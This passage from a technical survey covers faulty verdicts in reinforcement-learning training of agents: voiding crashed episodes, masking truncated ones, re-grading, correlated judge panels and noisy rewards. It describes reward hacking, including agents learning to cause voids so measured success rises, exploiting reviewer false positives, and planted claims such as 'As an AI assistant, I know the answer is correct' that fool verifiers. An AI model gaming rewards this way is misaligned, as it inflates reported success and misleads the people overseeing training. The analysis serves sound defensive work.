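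Yang and colleagues retry faults on their closed list a limited number of times. If there is still no verdict, the verifier returns −1, a marker outside the normal reward range of 0 to 1. The trainer leaves those episodes out of the mean, the standard deviation and the update, and divides the loss by the number of episodes that remain. If the trainer counted the −1s as rewards, the group of eight would have a mean of 0. The four real fails would get an advantage of 0, and each crash would get −1.41.

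Retrying will not fix some faults on such a list. In one benchmark that Yang and colleagues connected to their system, the test program tried to open a missing file before it reached the agent's design. The list has to identify causes as well as symptoms. Yang and colleagues mention compiler crashes and simulation timeouts among the events that can prevent a verdict, but generated code can cause both.

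In *ClawGym II*, Song, Bai and colleagues (2026) trained agents through complete products such as Claude Code, whose internal workings the trainer can't see. They excluded episodes with explicit sandbox failures, such as HTTP errors or a sandbox that never started, from the group statistics and the update. They stopped long episodes at a time limit, but they did not list reaching it as a sandbox failure.

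They also discard episodes whose records split into too many branches, which usually means the agent got stuck in repeated or failed generation. This keeps corrupted records out of training, but it also discards failures the agent may have caused. Training stayed stable for 200 to 400 steps, so there was no obvious harm, but counting these episodes as fails would be safer whenever the agent's own malformed commands caused the branching.

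Rules for voiding faulty episodes work only when somebody notices the fault. In an audit of early training episodes for KAT-Coder-V2, the predecessor of KAT-Coder-V2.5, about 16% contained at least one sandbox fault. If those faults had occurred independently, 75% of groups of eight episodes would have had at least one affected episode. Some faults were easy to see, such as the timeouts that invalidated 6% to 7% of episodes. These happened because the servers' disks were about 95% full, and constant clean-up slowed the sandboxes until episodes ran out of time. Better disk management cut these timeouts to below 1%.

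In a further 6% to 7%, the verdict was corrupted because the verifier read the wrong system settings. These verdicts looked like ordinary passes and fails, so no rule for crashes would have caught them. After the team fixed these and other faults, the overall error rate fell from 16% to below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often.

### Why an agent could learn to cause voids

A voided episode has an advantage of zero, as if it had earned the group's average reward. That is better than a fail, so an agent that is likely to fail gains by causing a void.

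An episode in the group of eight that has gone badly might have only a 5% chance of passing. If the agent continues, its expected advantage is 0.05 × 1.41 − 0.95 × 0.71, or about −0.60. If the episode crashes and the trainer voids it, the advantage is 0. An advantage of 0 doesn't directly reinforce the crash, but training makes visible failures less likely, which leaves more probability for everything else the agent might do, including crashing.

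The effect on the whole training run follows from two quantities. Let P be the share of episodes that reach a verdict, and S the success rate among those episodes. The overall success rate, counting voids as failures, is P × S. For large groups, and without the division by the standard deviation, the average update then has these parts, where ∇ stands for the change to the agent that raises a quantity fastest:

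| Treatment of voids | Average update |
|---|---|
| Count as fails | P∇S + S∇P |
| Remove after averaging | P∇S + (1 − P)S∇P |
| Remove before averaging | P∇S |

The term with ∇P pushes the agent to reach a verdict, whether pass or fail. This pressure is at full strength when unsettled episodes count as fails, and it disappears when the trainer removes them before averaging. If the trainer removes them after averaging, the pressure is (1 − P) times its full strength, or a quarter when two of the eight episodes in a group crash.

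Without that pressure, training improves only S, and an agent can raise S without completing any more tasks. Suppose it passes 30 of 100 episodes and fails 70. If it learns to turn 50 of those failures into voids, its measured success rate rises from 30% to 60%, but it still completes only 30 tasks.

The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes an experiment that closely fits this analysis. The team trained a mathematics model with a limit of about 8,000 tokens (word fragments) and compared three ways of treating answers that hit the limit: counting them as failures, removing them before averaging, and removing them after averaging. Removing them before averaging raised accuracy among the finished answers, as intended, but the share of unfinished answers also rose steadily, and overall accuracy fell. The team called this "a form of reward hacking". Removing them after averaging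 gave results between those of the other two treatments.

Training no longer discouraged long answers, and this was enough to make more of them hit the limit. The model may not have learned to do so on purpose. As more episodes were voided, each update also had less data, which may have contributed to the poor results.

Crashing a sandbox is harder than writing a long answer, but an agent that can run any program has many ways to do it. The best protection is to count a crash as a fail when the agent caused it, as Pu and colleagues do. Doubtful cases should also count as fails unless there is positive evidence of a server fault. This adds some false negatives, but an agent can't benefit from causing them.

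A cap on voids helps when their cause is hard to identify. If server faults hit 2% of episodes independently, three or more voids in a group of eight should occur only about once in 2,400 groups. A group that exceeds the cap needs investigation before the trainer uses it. A server outage will usually affect many unrelated tasks at once, whereas voids that the agent causes should cluster around particular tasks or commands. If the agent appears to have caused the voids, those above the cap should become fails.

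Running a fixed, scripted solution on the same servers provides a baseline. If the agent's void rate rises during training while the script's stays the same, the agent's behaviour is the likely cause. Yang and colleagues also halt training when too many episodes lack a verdict, which prevents a broken server from shrinking the data unnoticed.

### Episodes that run into a limit

A verifier can sometimes score an episode that runs out of time, turns or tokens. If the database shows that the agent cancelled the right order and told the customer, the verifier can pass the episode even though the agent never formally stopped. The verifier has much less evidence when a mathematics answer is cut off before its last line.

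Whether to penalize an agent for exceeding a limit also depends on the type of limit. The agent's behaviour determines how many turns and tokens it uses, but how long it takes also depends on the server, as the KAT-Coder-V2.5 team found when its disks filled up. It is therefore reasonable to penalize the agent for exceeding a turn or token limit it knows about, and to check the server's condition before penalizing it for a timeout.

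If an episode ends before the task is finished, the trainer can either penalise it or mask it, which means leaving it out of the update. Most of the evidence on this choice comes from mathematics. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) describes training a model in stages with longer and longer limits and comparing penalising with masking at each stage.

| Limit, in tokens | Effect of masking unfinished answers |
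|---|---|
| 8,000 | Clear benefit |
| 16,000 | Smaller benefit |
| 24,000 | Almost no difference |
| 32,000 | Worse than penalising them |

At the shortest limit, about 30% of answers were too long at first, and penalising them added a lot of noise because many might have been right if allowed to finish. With a longer limit, fewer good answers were cut off, and the penalty taught the model to be concise. At 32,000 tokens, masking did modestly worse than the penalty, scoring 70.2% on the AIME 2024 mathematics competition compared with 71.4%. The team estimates the random variation in one such score at 0.7 points. The gap was wider on one set of coding problems, where masking scored 45.1% and the penalty 48.0%.

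The Skywork team found no such benefit at 8,000 tokens. About 40% of the answers in its main run were too long at first, yet penalising them cut the average answer from about 12,500 tokens to 5,400 without reducing accuracy in later tests with a 32,000-token limit. Masking didn't improve accuracy at that longer limit either. Gupta and Joshi summarise the evidence as favouring masking at short limits but not at long ones, though the claim about long limits has better support.

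*Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning models, suggests that the effect of masking depends on which answers the limit cuts off. At 8,000 tokens, masking removed many answers that were long but still sensibly reasoned, and the model learned to write shorter ones. At 20,000 tokens, it led to longer answers. The 8,000-token result contrasts with the Skywork experiment, where masking before averaging made unfinished answers more common. Skywork started from a different model that had already learned to write very long solutions, which may explain some of the disagreement.

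The evidence on agents is thinner. *SWE-Master* (2026), a paper on training coding agents, tests advice from work on an earlier agent called DeepSWE (not Datacurve's benchmark) to mask episodes that hit a limit. With masking, the agent's reward steadily declined until training collapsed, while training with the team's own reward rule remained stable. The team suggests that masking had worked for DeepSWE because that agent started without prior training on examples and practised on easier tasks. But the comparison changed both the reward rule and the masking, so it doesn't show that masking alone caused the collapse.

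Two other teams mask unfinished episodes after averaging. *ScienceIDE* does this for coding agents with a limit of 50 turns, and *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) does it for web-research agents. The second team wanted to stop unfinished episodes from destabilising the update while still letting them influence the group's average. Masking after averaging is a mistake when a server crashes, but it is a defensible compromise when the agent hits a limit, because the agent gets no direct penalty for being cut off and some of the pressure to finish remains.

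*Long-MDR* (2026), also on training research agents, instead penalises an episode for reaching the limit only if its answer is wrong, so an agent isn't penalised for taking many steps to find the right answer. The rule also stops valid episodes from scoring below zero. Otherwise, an episode that broke the tool-calling rules and scored zero could outscore them.

For an agent with a generous turn limit, a sensible default is to check the final state and count an unfinished task as a failure. Masking is more useful when a temporarily short limit cuts off many promising episodes, as long as the share of unfinished episodes doesn't start to rise. The choice makes little difference when episodes rarely reach the limit, as in Pu and colleagues' main run, where only 0.18% reached the token limit.

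### Keeping voids in the count

Voided episodes should be excluded from the update but kept in the records. *Silent Success* (2026), on automatic checks that pass without doing their job, describes what can happen when excluded cases aren't accounted for. A database wasn't ready when testing began, so the system correctly marked the affected cases as unavailable. It then counted violations only among the remaining cases and never compared the number of those cases with the number it should have tested. The software passed its release check for about two weeks despite the fault.

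Length limits can hide tasks in the same way. Yang and colleagues found that their limit on task description length had removed only a few training tasks but more than two-thirds of the validation tasks from one hardware benchmark. Until they raised the limit, the reported score covered only the tasks with the shortest descriptions.

A training log should record how many episodes were planned, passed, failed, rerun and voided, with a cause for each void. It should break these counts down by task and agent version, because an acceptable overall void rate can hide a task in which half the episodes are voided.

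The log also makes it possible to test how much the exclusions could matter. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026), a study of incomplete records, describes such a test. The team's rules excluded runs in which a record file was empty, but the data loss it was studying could also leave a file empty. The team therefore planned to report its main result a second time, counting every excluded run as a failure of the method.

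The same calculation works for an agent. Suppose 1,000 episodes produce 300 passes, 540 fails and 160 voids. The success rate among episodes with a verdict is 36%. It would be 30% if all the voided episodes had failed and 46% if they had all succeeded. An apparent improvement from 36% to 40% between two versions of the agent is within that range, so it could come entirely from a change in which episodes the trainer voids.

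## Re-grading disputed verdicts

Re-grading means sending an episode to a stronger verifier or a person for a second judgement, which may settle what happened before anyone voids the episode or scores it by default. The first verifier has to use little enough compute to run on every episode, so it often leaves out evidence that a slower reviewer could consider. A re-grade that someone requests is called an appeal.

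Suppose the order in the cancellation task has shipped, and the agent correctly tells the customer that the courier scanned it "yesterday". The verifier searches the reply for a calendar date, finds none and returns a fail. To fix this, someone has to notice the verdict, check the reply against the database, overturn the fail and change the verifier so that it passes correct replies like this one.

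### What prompts a second look

A good reviewer is too expensive to use on everything, so re-grading needs triggers. Each one finds some kinds of error and misses others.

| Trigger | What it tends to find | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The verifier rejects the episode | Right answers in an unexpected form | Every false positive |
| Two verifiers disagree | Errors that only one of them makes | Errors they share |
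| The verifier reports low confidence | Missing evidence | Confident mistakes |
| No episode in the group passes | Tests that are too strict, broken tasks | Faults that let some episodes through |
| The agent objects | Contradictions it met while working | False positives, which it has no reason to report |
| Random selection | The overall error rate | Most individual errors |

When every answer sampled for a problem fails, that group of answers is a good candidate for re-grading, because it would otherwise contribute nothing to training. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) used two language models to re-judge the answers from a mathematics training run. Early in the run, the rule-based answer matcher found no correct answer for 50% of the problems, while the language models found none for 35%. By the models' judgement, then, about three in ten of the groups that the matcher had failed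 entirely contained a correct answer.

Disagreement between verifiers is a reason to check an answer again, but it isn't evidence that the answer should pass. Gupta and Joshi cite a comparison in which most of the answers that verifiers disagreed about were wrong.

Low confidence works as a trigger only if it signals that the verifier is likely to be wrong. Wang and colleagues trained the judge in VeriCUA to request an inspection of the live environment when its verdict was likely to be wrong. A correct verdict received a reward of 1.0 if the judge relied on the existing record and 0.7 if it first requested an inspection. A wrong verdict received −0.7 without an inspection and −0.3 with one, and failing to reach a verdict received −1.0. If an inspection always revealed the truth, the judge would maximise its expected reward by requesting one whenever its unaided verdict had less than an 82%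 chance of being right. When the trained judge later supplied the rewards for an agent, it requested an inspection in only about 4% of episodes.

Random selection is the only trigger in the table that gives an unbiased estimate of the error rate. Gupta and Joshi summarise a study by Cai and colleagues in which sending about 10% of a rule's rejections to a small model was enough to estimate the rule's false-negative rate during training.

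### From a trigger to a ruling

The reviewer needs the success condition, the final state of the environment and the full record of the episode. Who should decide a dispute depends on the question. If a task asks for the date a courier scanned a parcel and the agent answers "yesterday", a stronger verifier can decide whether the scan happened yesterday, but only the task's author can decide whether "yesterday" counts as giving the date. A ruling that would change what the task means should go to the author, even when every reviewer agrees on the facts.

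*SearchAuditor* (Liang, Liu et al., 2026) describes a useful model for deciding disputed verdicts. Its system explains why a web-research agent got an answer wrong. It runs three audits of the same record in parallel. One reads the record as a whole, another traces each unmet requirement back to the decision that first neglected it, and the third works forward from the start. An adjudicator then rereads the original messages around every step that an audit blamed, and must cite messages to support its ruling. It treats agreement among the audits as a clue, not a majority vote, so it can side with one audit against the other two if the record supports it.

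On 1,243 failed episodes, this system found the cause and proposed an adequate repair in 32.3% of cases using GPT-5.5, compared with 26.6% for the best alternative. That comparison doesn't isolate the adjudicator's contribution. The system is also told that each episode failed, so it doesn't have to judge whether the verdict was right. But its rule about citing evidence also works well for disputed verdicts, because anyone can check a cited database record, while three audits by the same model can share a mistake. The low success rate is a good reason for a person to confirm the cause of a wrong verdict before editing the verifier.

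Someone's decision must be final, and the number of reviews should be fixed in advance. If a failed episode could go from reviewer to reviewer until one passed it, false passes would accumulate. Three independent reviewers, each with a 5% false-positive rate, would together pass 14% of the episodes in which the agent had not done the task. A sensible order is the verifier, then a stronger model, then a person for the cases the model can't settle, much as OpenAI had a second team check every fault its engineers reported in SWE-bench Verified. If the person can't settle the case either, the rules for unsettled episodes apply.

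A ruling affects the agent's training only if it arrives before the trainer calculates the group's advantages. A model can usually rule in time, but a person often can't. Changing one verdict changes the advantage of every episode in the group, so the trainer should wait for all of the group's rulings. It should also apply the same ruling to every episode with the same fault, so that two agents that both wrote "yesterday" don't get opposite rewards.

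The record of a ruling should contain the original verdict, the verifier version, what triggered the review, the evidence, the new verdict and the cause of the error. For the shipped order, it might read, "The verdict is changed from fail to pass. The scan record is dated the day before the reply. The verifier accepts only calendar dates. It should also accept relative dates."

The author then changes the verifier and adds the episode to the trial submissions, so that someone will notice if a later edit brings the fault back. The new version re-scores the stored episodes of that task, including the passes, because a looser date rule might let through replies that should fail. Re-scoring corrects the reported success rates, but it doesn't undo what the agent has learned. If many verdicts change, it may be worth resuming training from an earlier saved version of the agent.

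### Asking a model only when the rule rejects

The most thoroughly tested form of re-grading starts when a verifier rejects an answer. In mathematics, almost every answer that a rule-based matcher accepts is right, so a model can focus on re-grading the rejections.

Xu and colleagues first measured how many of a popular matcher's rejections were wrong. They took 226,000 rejected answers and counted an answer as correct only if two language models both marked it correct. By that standard, 87,000 (38.5%) were correct. A manual check of 200 of these found one mistake. The 38.5% is a share of rejections, not a false-negative rate. The most common cause of wrong rejections was ordinary language in the answer or the reference, such as "odd" where the reference was "any odd number of participants".

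TinyV is a model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained on 159,000 labelled examples to review answers that the matcher rejects. It reads the problem, the reference answer and the rejected answer, and returns only "True" or "False". Running it adds 6% to the time for each training step. A version that reasoned before answering gave similar results but increased training time from 19 hours to 54.

With TinyV, average scores on four mathematics benchmarks rose by 2.6 points for one model (from 51.8% to 54.5%) and 2.8 points for another (from 57.2% to 60.0%). Much of the gain comes from one benchmark, which the team built from problems whose correct answers the matcher tends to reject. Without that benchmark, the gains shrink to 0.2 and 1.6 points. These smaller figures may understate TinyV's benefit, because the matcher graded the other three benchmarks and would have failed some correct answers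 there too. However, the training problems were ones on which the matcher was known to err, so training on an ordinary problem set would probably produce smaller gains.

Huang and colleagues tested the same arrangement, with the reviewer being an off-the-shelf reasoning model of similar size. Average accuracy rose from 55.0% with the rule alone to 57.3%, and training took 25.7% longer. On general science questions, where the rule accepted fewer than half of the right answers, accuracy rose by 3.6 points.

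Their reviewer recovered only half of the wrongly rejected answers in the training set they used, and 30% of the answers it recovered were wrong. The combined verifier still had a precision above 98%, because recovered answers were a small share of everything it accepted.

A more accurate reviewer doesn't necessarily produce a better agent. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned their reviewer to recognise more correct answers, its test scores improved, but the model trained with it reached only 55.6% because it learned to trigger the reviewer's false positives. Gupta and Joshi report another verifier that was much more accurate than a standard matcher on fixed answers but only 0.8 points better as a reward. They also note that studies rarely report the reviewer's false-positive rate. Xu and colleagues don't give one for TinyV, although that rate largely determines whether this kind of appeal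 is safe.

### What a one-sided appeal does to the errors

Suppose an agent completes the task in 100 of 1,000 episodes. The first verifier has a false-positive rate of 2% and a false-negative rate of 20%, so it accepts 80 of the 100 successes and 18 of the 900 failures. A reviewer with a false-positive rate of 5% and a false-negative rate of 10% then re-grades the 902 rejections. The reviewer accepts 18 of the 20 rejected successes, but also 44 of the 882 rejected failures.

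The verifier and reviewer together accept 98 successes and 62 failures. J rises from 0.78 to 0.91, while the share of accepted episodes in which the agent did the task falls from 82% to 61%. Both can happen because J gives equal weight to the error rates among successes and failures, even though there are nine times as many failures.

Let FP₁ and FN₁ be the first verifier's error rates, and FP₂ and FN₂ the reviewer's rates on the episodes it re-grades. Then:

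combined false-positive rate = FP₁ + (1 − FP₁) × FP₂

combined false-negative rate = FN₁ × FN₂

change in J = FN₁ × (1 − FN₂) − (1 − FP₁) × FP₂

In the example, J changes by 0.18 − 0.049, or about +0.13. It would fall if the reviewer's false-positive rate were above 18.4%.

If a share s of all episodes did the task, the share of accepted episodes that did it is

s × (1 − FN₁FN₂) ÷ [s × (1 − FN₁FN₂) + (1 − s) × (FP₁ + (1 − FP₁) × FP₂)]

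This share falls whenever the reviewer's rescues are less reliable than the verifier's original passes, which happens if

FN₁ × (1 − FN₂) ÷ [(1 − FP₁) × FP₂] < (1 − FN₁) ÷ FP₁

The success rate s cancels out of this condition. To keep the share from falling below 82% in the example, the reviewer would need a false-positive rate below about 0.5%. The size of the fall does depend on s. If the agent did the task in half of the episodes, the share would drop only from 98% to 93%.

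The share of rejections that are wrong matters most. In the example, only 20 of 902 are wrong, so even a good reviewer would mostly reinstate incorrect answers. In the collection that Xu and colleagues audited, 38.5% were wrong. The same reviewer would reinstate about 78,000 correct answers there and 7,000 incorrect ones, so 92% of the answers it reinstated would be correct.

The reviewer's rates must be measured on rejected episodes, because these are often the hard ones. If the reviewer recovered only half of the rejected successes, as Huang and colleagues' reviewer did, J in the example would be 0.83 instead of 0.91.

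Very hard tasks are the most vulnerable to mistaken passes. When none of the eight episodes in a group completed the task, the first verifier alone still passes at least one of them 15% of the time. Adding the appeal raises this to 44%, and a lone mistaken pass gets the largest possible advantage. When no episode in a group passes the first verifier, it therefore makes sense to use re-grading mainly to find faults in the task, and to require stronger evidence before changing a fail to a pass.

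The same reviewer can also re-grade passes, or everything:

| What the reviewer re-grades | Reviews | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | J | Share of accepted episodes that did the task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 80 | 18 | 0.78 | 82% |
| Rejections | 902 | 98 | 62 | 0.91 | 61% |
| Passes | 98 | 72 | 1 | 0.72 | 99% |
| Everything | 1,000 | 90 | 45 | 0.85 | 67% |

Re-grading only the rejections cannot lower the false-positive rate below the first verifier's, because nobody re-examines its passes. This matters little for a strict answer matcher at the start of training, but much more for a lenient model judge, weak unit tests or a state check that passes when nothing has changed. Passes from these last three need spot checks from the beginning, and passes from any verifier need them when the pass rate jumps.

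The reviewer's decisions to change a fail to a pass also need checking. In the example, about seven in ten of them are mistakes. Spot checks should go to someone more reliable than the ordinary reviewer, or require positive evidence of failure before overturning a pass. Otherwise, re-grading overturns a tenth of the correct passes, as the row for passes shows.

### Reviewers that collect new evidence

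A reviewer who sees the same screenshots as the first verifier may have to make the same guess. Some newer verifiers can instead inspect the environment the agent left behind.

*Agentic Reward Modeling* describes VAGEN, which starts with the evidence that is easiest to get, the final screenshot and a summary of the agent's actions. If these aren't enough for a verdict, it retrieves earlier screenshots. If those aren't enough either, it runs commands or operates the desktop itself, for example to read a setting that no screenshot shows. It returns its verdict with low, medium or high confidence.

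Using Claude Sonnet 4.5, VAGEN agreed with human labels on 92.9% of a strong agent's desktop episodes and 93.4% of a weak agent's. Its precision and recall imply a false-positive rate of about 11% and a false-negative rate of about 5% for the strong agent. For the weak agent, the rates are about 5% and 10%, the same as those of the reviewer in the worked example.

Agreement with the benchmark's test scripts was lower, at 83.1% and 85.0%, partly because the scripts marked some real successes as failures. Without the tools for interacting with the environment, agreement with the scripts fell to 78.5% and 79.2%. Training the weak agent with rewards from VAGEN raised its success rate from 22.4% to 34.3%, compared with 30.5% for the next best verifier.

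VAGEN depends heavily on the model that runs it. When Wang and colleagues ran it on a model with 4 billion parameters, it agreed with the scripted checks in only 64% of episodes across three benchmarks. VeriCUA, with a trained judge of the same size, averaged 74%, with 82.0% on desktop tasks, 77.5% on phone tasks and only 62.75% on difficult web tasks. On the desktop tasks, agreement was 74% when the judge had only the record and 82% when it could request up to two rounds of inspection.

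Re-grading well depends largely on asking for the right evidence. In one task, the agent had to disable the "Presenter Console" in presentation software. An untrained judge asked whether the console was disabled, and the model carrying out the inspection searched for nine steps without finding the setting. When VeriCUA's judge asked the same question and named the menu containing the setting, the inspection took two steps.

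During agent training, the trained judge rejected 4.6% of real successes, compared with 10.0% for the untrained version. The agent improved modestly. The share of 280 tasks that it solved at least once in four attempts rose from 43.9% to 47.1%, a gain of nine tasks, five of which had already been gained with the untrained judge. Both the judge's training and these error rates treat the scripted checks as correct. If the scripts reject real successes, as they did in the VAGEN study, the judge learns some of those mistakes.

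A reviewer can destroy evidence while inspecting it, so reviewers should have read-only access to files and settings. Read-only access also lets them repeat the inspection. VAGEN's accuracy improved when it examined the same final state several times and took the majority verdict, probably because separate runs checked different things.

### Why nine judges are worth about two

Developers often try to make a model judge more reliable by adding other judges and taking a majority vote. This works well if the judges make independent mistakes. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) tested whether they do, using nine models from seven families.

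The judges had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The majority view of 100 people served as the correct answer. For each pair of judges, Kohli calculated the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the judges always fail on the same items. With k judges and an average correlation of φ, the number of independent votes they are worth is

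effective votes = k ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

The average correlation between judges on the main set of items was 0.39, so nine judges were equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. Five judges were already equivalent to about 2.0, and adding more judges with the same correlation could not raise the total above 2.6.

The panel of nine judges was right on 72.0% of items, and its best member was right on 71.8%. On two other sets, the best judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. Even when all nine judges agreed, they were right only 90.9% of the time. Kohli also tried giving more weight to the better judges and modelling each judge's errors, but these methods recovered at most 11% of the accuracy lost because the judges' errors were correlated, even with access to the correct answers.

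These were short language questions, many chosen because people disagree about the answer, so the numbers may not apply to agent episodes. When judges were asked to pick the better of two responses, the result was similar, at 2.0 effective votes. Gupta and Joshi mention another study where a method that allows for correlated errors did better than majority voting on most benchmarks, but they found no test of either approach in training.

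A unanimous panel is therefore weaker evidence for re-grading than it looks, and looking for disagreement between similar judges misses many errors. Verifiers that use different evidence should be less correlated. A state check doesn't read the agent's reply, and a judge that reads only the conversation can't be misled by a wrong database field. If three such verifiers had an average correlation of 0.1, they would be worth 2.5 votes, which is more than Kohli's nine are worth. This applies only if they test the same thing. A state check and a conversation judge may each cover a different part of the success condition, in which case the episode should have to satisfy both.

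### When the agent argues its own case

An agent sometimes has information that the verifier lacks, such as that two instructions contradict each other or that the record the verifier reads is out of date. Letting the agent object can expose broken tasks, and in *ImpossibleBench* the option to flag a task gave agents an alternative to cheating.

Rewarding successful objections is dangerous because it trains the agent to produce whatever text persuades the reviewer, whether or not the agent completed the task. So far, the evidence for this risk comes mainly from attacks on verifiers that read submitted answers, not from training runs with appeals.

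Huang and colleagues gave verifiers wrong answers to mathematics problems, disguised in various ways. One small mathematics model accepted 77.9% of the wrong answers that came with an explanation, and a larger one from the same family accepted 61.6%. Their own fine-tuned reviewer accepted 35% of wrong answers that opened with a claim such as "As an AI assistant, I know the answer is correct". Larger models usually accepted fewer wrong answers, but not always. A general model with 14 billion parameters accepted none of those with explanations, while one with 32 billion accepted 16.6%. Two verifiers trained to return a verdict without writing out any reasoning accepted at most about 1% of them.

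Suppose the agent in the worked example learned to raise the reviewer's false-positive rate from 5% to 30%. The verifier and reviewer together would then accept 283 of the 900 failures instead of 62, and J would fall to 0.67, which is worse than the 0.78 without appeals.

Withholding the agent's argument from the reviewer removes most of this incentive. VAGEN's summary of an episode keeps what the agent saw and did but drops its plans and interpretations. *Agentic Reward Modeling* found mixed support for this approach. Adding the agent's text and actions to a judge that had seen only screenshots lowered the judge's accuracy from 86.7% to 85.3% when judging the weak agent, whose reasoning contained many errors, but raised it from 83.7% to 84.7% when judging the strong one.

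An agent's objection can start a review without counting as evidence. The agent could submit a pointer, such as the number of the order record that the verifier should have read, and the reviewer would look up the record without seeing any argument from the agent. If the record doesn't support the objection, the failing verdict stands.

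## How far training tolerates wrong verdicts

Some wrong verdicts will reach the training program even after repairs and re-grading. Two papers from spring 2026 have nearly opposite titles about how much these errors matter: *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye, 2026) and *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026). They study different kinds of error. The easiest kind to analyse is random error, where the chance of a wrong verdict depends only on whether the agent did the task, not on the approach it took.

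### Why random errors shrink the signal by J

Suppose an agent succeeds in a quarter of its episodes, and its verifier has a false-positive rate of 10% and a false-negative rate of 30%, so J is 0.6.

| | Correct verdicts | Verdicts with errors |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward of a success | 1 | 0.7 |
| Average reward of a failure | 0 | 0.1 |
| Mean reward of all episodes | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Success compared with the mean | +0.75 | +0.45 |
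| Failure compared with the mean | −0.25 | −0.15 |

The push towards successes and away from failures is therefore, on average, 0.6 times as strong as it would be with correct verdicts.

The same thing happens at any success rate s. If FP and FN are the false positive and false negative rates, and J = 1 − FP − FN, the mean reward is FP + J × s. A success earns 1 − FN on average, which is J × (1 − s) above the mean, and a failure earns FP on average, which is J × s below it. With a perfect verifier these distances would be 1 − s and s, so random errors multiply both by J.

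Dividing by the standard deviation adds a second factor. El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, show that for large groups

share of the signal that remains = J × (standard deviation with correct verdicts ÷ standard deviation with errors)

In the example, the two standard deviations are equal, so 60% of the signal remains. If the agent succeeded in only 5% of episodes, 39% would remain, because the wrong passes would add a lot of variation unrelated to success. In groups of eight at that 5% success rate, about 55% would remain.

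### Learning, drift and collapse

Rad and colleagues use this result to predict the course of a whole training run. In the simplest version of their model, p is the share of episodes that don't do the task, η is the learning rate and σ is the standard deviation of the rewards. Then

rate of change of p = −η × (J ÷ σ) × p² × (1 − p)²

As long as the agent sometimes succeeds and sometimes fails, everything on the right except J is positive, so the direction of change depends on the sign of J. If J is positive, failures become rarer as the agent learns. If J is zero, the failure rate only drifts randomly. If J is negative, failures spread until the agent hardly ever succeeds. The formula also implies that learning is slow on tasks the agent nearly always fails or nearly always completes.

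In this model, as long as J is positive, its value affects how fast the agent learns but not its final accuracy. With a J of 0.5, training should take roughly twice as many steps as with a perfect verifier.

To test the prediction, Rad and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter model on 10,239 Python tasks and flipped the unit tests' verdicts at random. They ran each setting five times, for 1,410 steps each, with groups of eight. Before training, the model solved about 12.8% of the 594 validation tasks on its first attempt.

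| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Solved after training | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0% | 0% | 20.8% | +8.0 |
| 0.7 | 20% | 10% | 18.6% | +5.8 |
| 0.3 | 0% | 70% | 16.0% | +3.2 |
| 0.3 | 70% | 0% | 14.6% | +1.8 |
| 0.0 | 50% | 50% | 13.4% | +0.6 |
| −0.1 | 60% | 50% | 0.16% | −12.6 |

The three regimes appear as predicted. The collapse at J = −0.1 is surprisingly severe for a verifier so close to chance, perhaps because the training software also gave overlong answers a reward of 0. That would have added false negatives and lowered J further.

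At a J of 0.3, the verifier with only false positives produced little more than half the gain of the one with only false negatives. The low starting success rate may explain this. When 13% of episodes succeed, a strict verifier with a 70% false-negative rate and no false positives passes about 4% of episodes, all correctly. A lenient verifier with a 70% false-positive rate and no false negatives passes 74%, but only 18% of those passes are correct, so it mostly reinforces failures. In groups of eight, the lenient verifier keeps about 27% of the average signal, compared with 33% for the strict one, and its updates are much noisier.

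By the same arithmetic, false negatives would be the more harmful error for an agent that nearly always succeeds. Rad and colleagues link their result to a formula for the last stage of training, but the formula predicts faster progress without false negatives, the opposite of what they observed.

Their runs were too short to show whether noisy training eventually catches up. *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR* tests this more directly with two small models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Adding computation by running more episodes per problem did not close the accuracy gap. A much longer run might still have closed it, because more episodes per problem do not add training steps.

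Many training programs also use a KL penalty, which penalises the agent for moving away from the starting model. Training then settles where the reward and the penalty balance. Random errors weaken the reward but not the penalty, so the agent stops closer to where it began, however long training lasts. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that the final accuracy is strictly lower in this case, and Rad and colleagues reach the same conclusion when they add the penalty to their model.

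### The evidence for tolerance

Plesner and colleagues trained a model with 8 billion parameters on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. Each time a task came up, they made a new random draw to decide whether to invert every test result for its group of 16 episodes. The scores below were measured late in training on 90 other exercises with correct tests. The untrained model scored 0.487.

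| Share of groups inverted | J | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 0.890 |
| 10% | 0.8 | 0.884 |
| 20% | 0.6 | 0.884 |
| 30% | 0.4 | 0.870 |
| 40% | 0.2 | 0.806 |
| 50% | 0.0 | 0.355 |

At 20%, the loss was only 0.6 points, although the 95% interval ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8. At 50%, the score varied widely between runs.

Gupta and Joshi report a similar result from a mathematics study by Lv and colleagues, who flipped the rewards for whole questions. With 40% of questions flipped, the MATH-500 score of a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters still rose from 4.8% to 72.0%, compared with 75.9% without flips. The model did not learn with 50% flipped, as the theory predicts for a J of 0. But a Llama model of similar size collapsed at 30%, where J is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

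Inverting verdicts on individual episodes harms training more than inverting them for whole groups. When Plesner and colleagues inverted the verdicts on 10% of individual episodes, the best score was 0.864, compared with 0.891 when they inverted 10% of groups and 0.900 with correct tests. A second model showed the same pattern, but these comparisons rest on few runs.

J is 0.8 whether the errors invert whole groups or affect single episodes, so it can't explain the difference between the two cases. Inverting a group reverses the sign of every advantage in it. If this happens to 10% of groups, the average signal is 0.9 − 0.1, or 0.8 times its full strength. Each group's episodes are still ranked either entirely correctly or entirely in reverse, whereas errors in single episodes mix correct and reversed rankings within a group.

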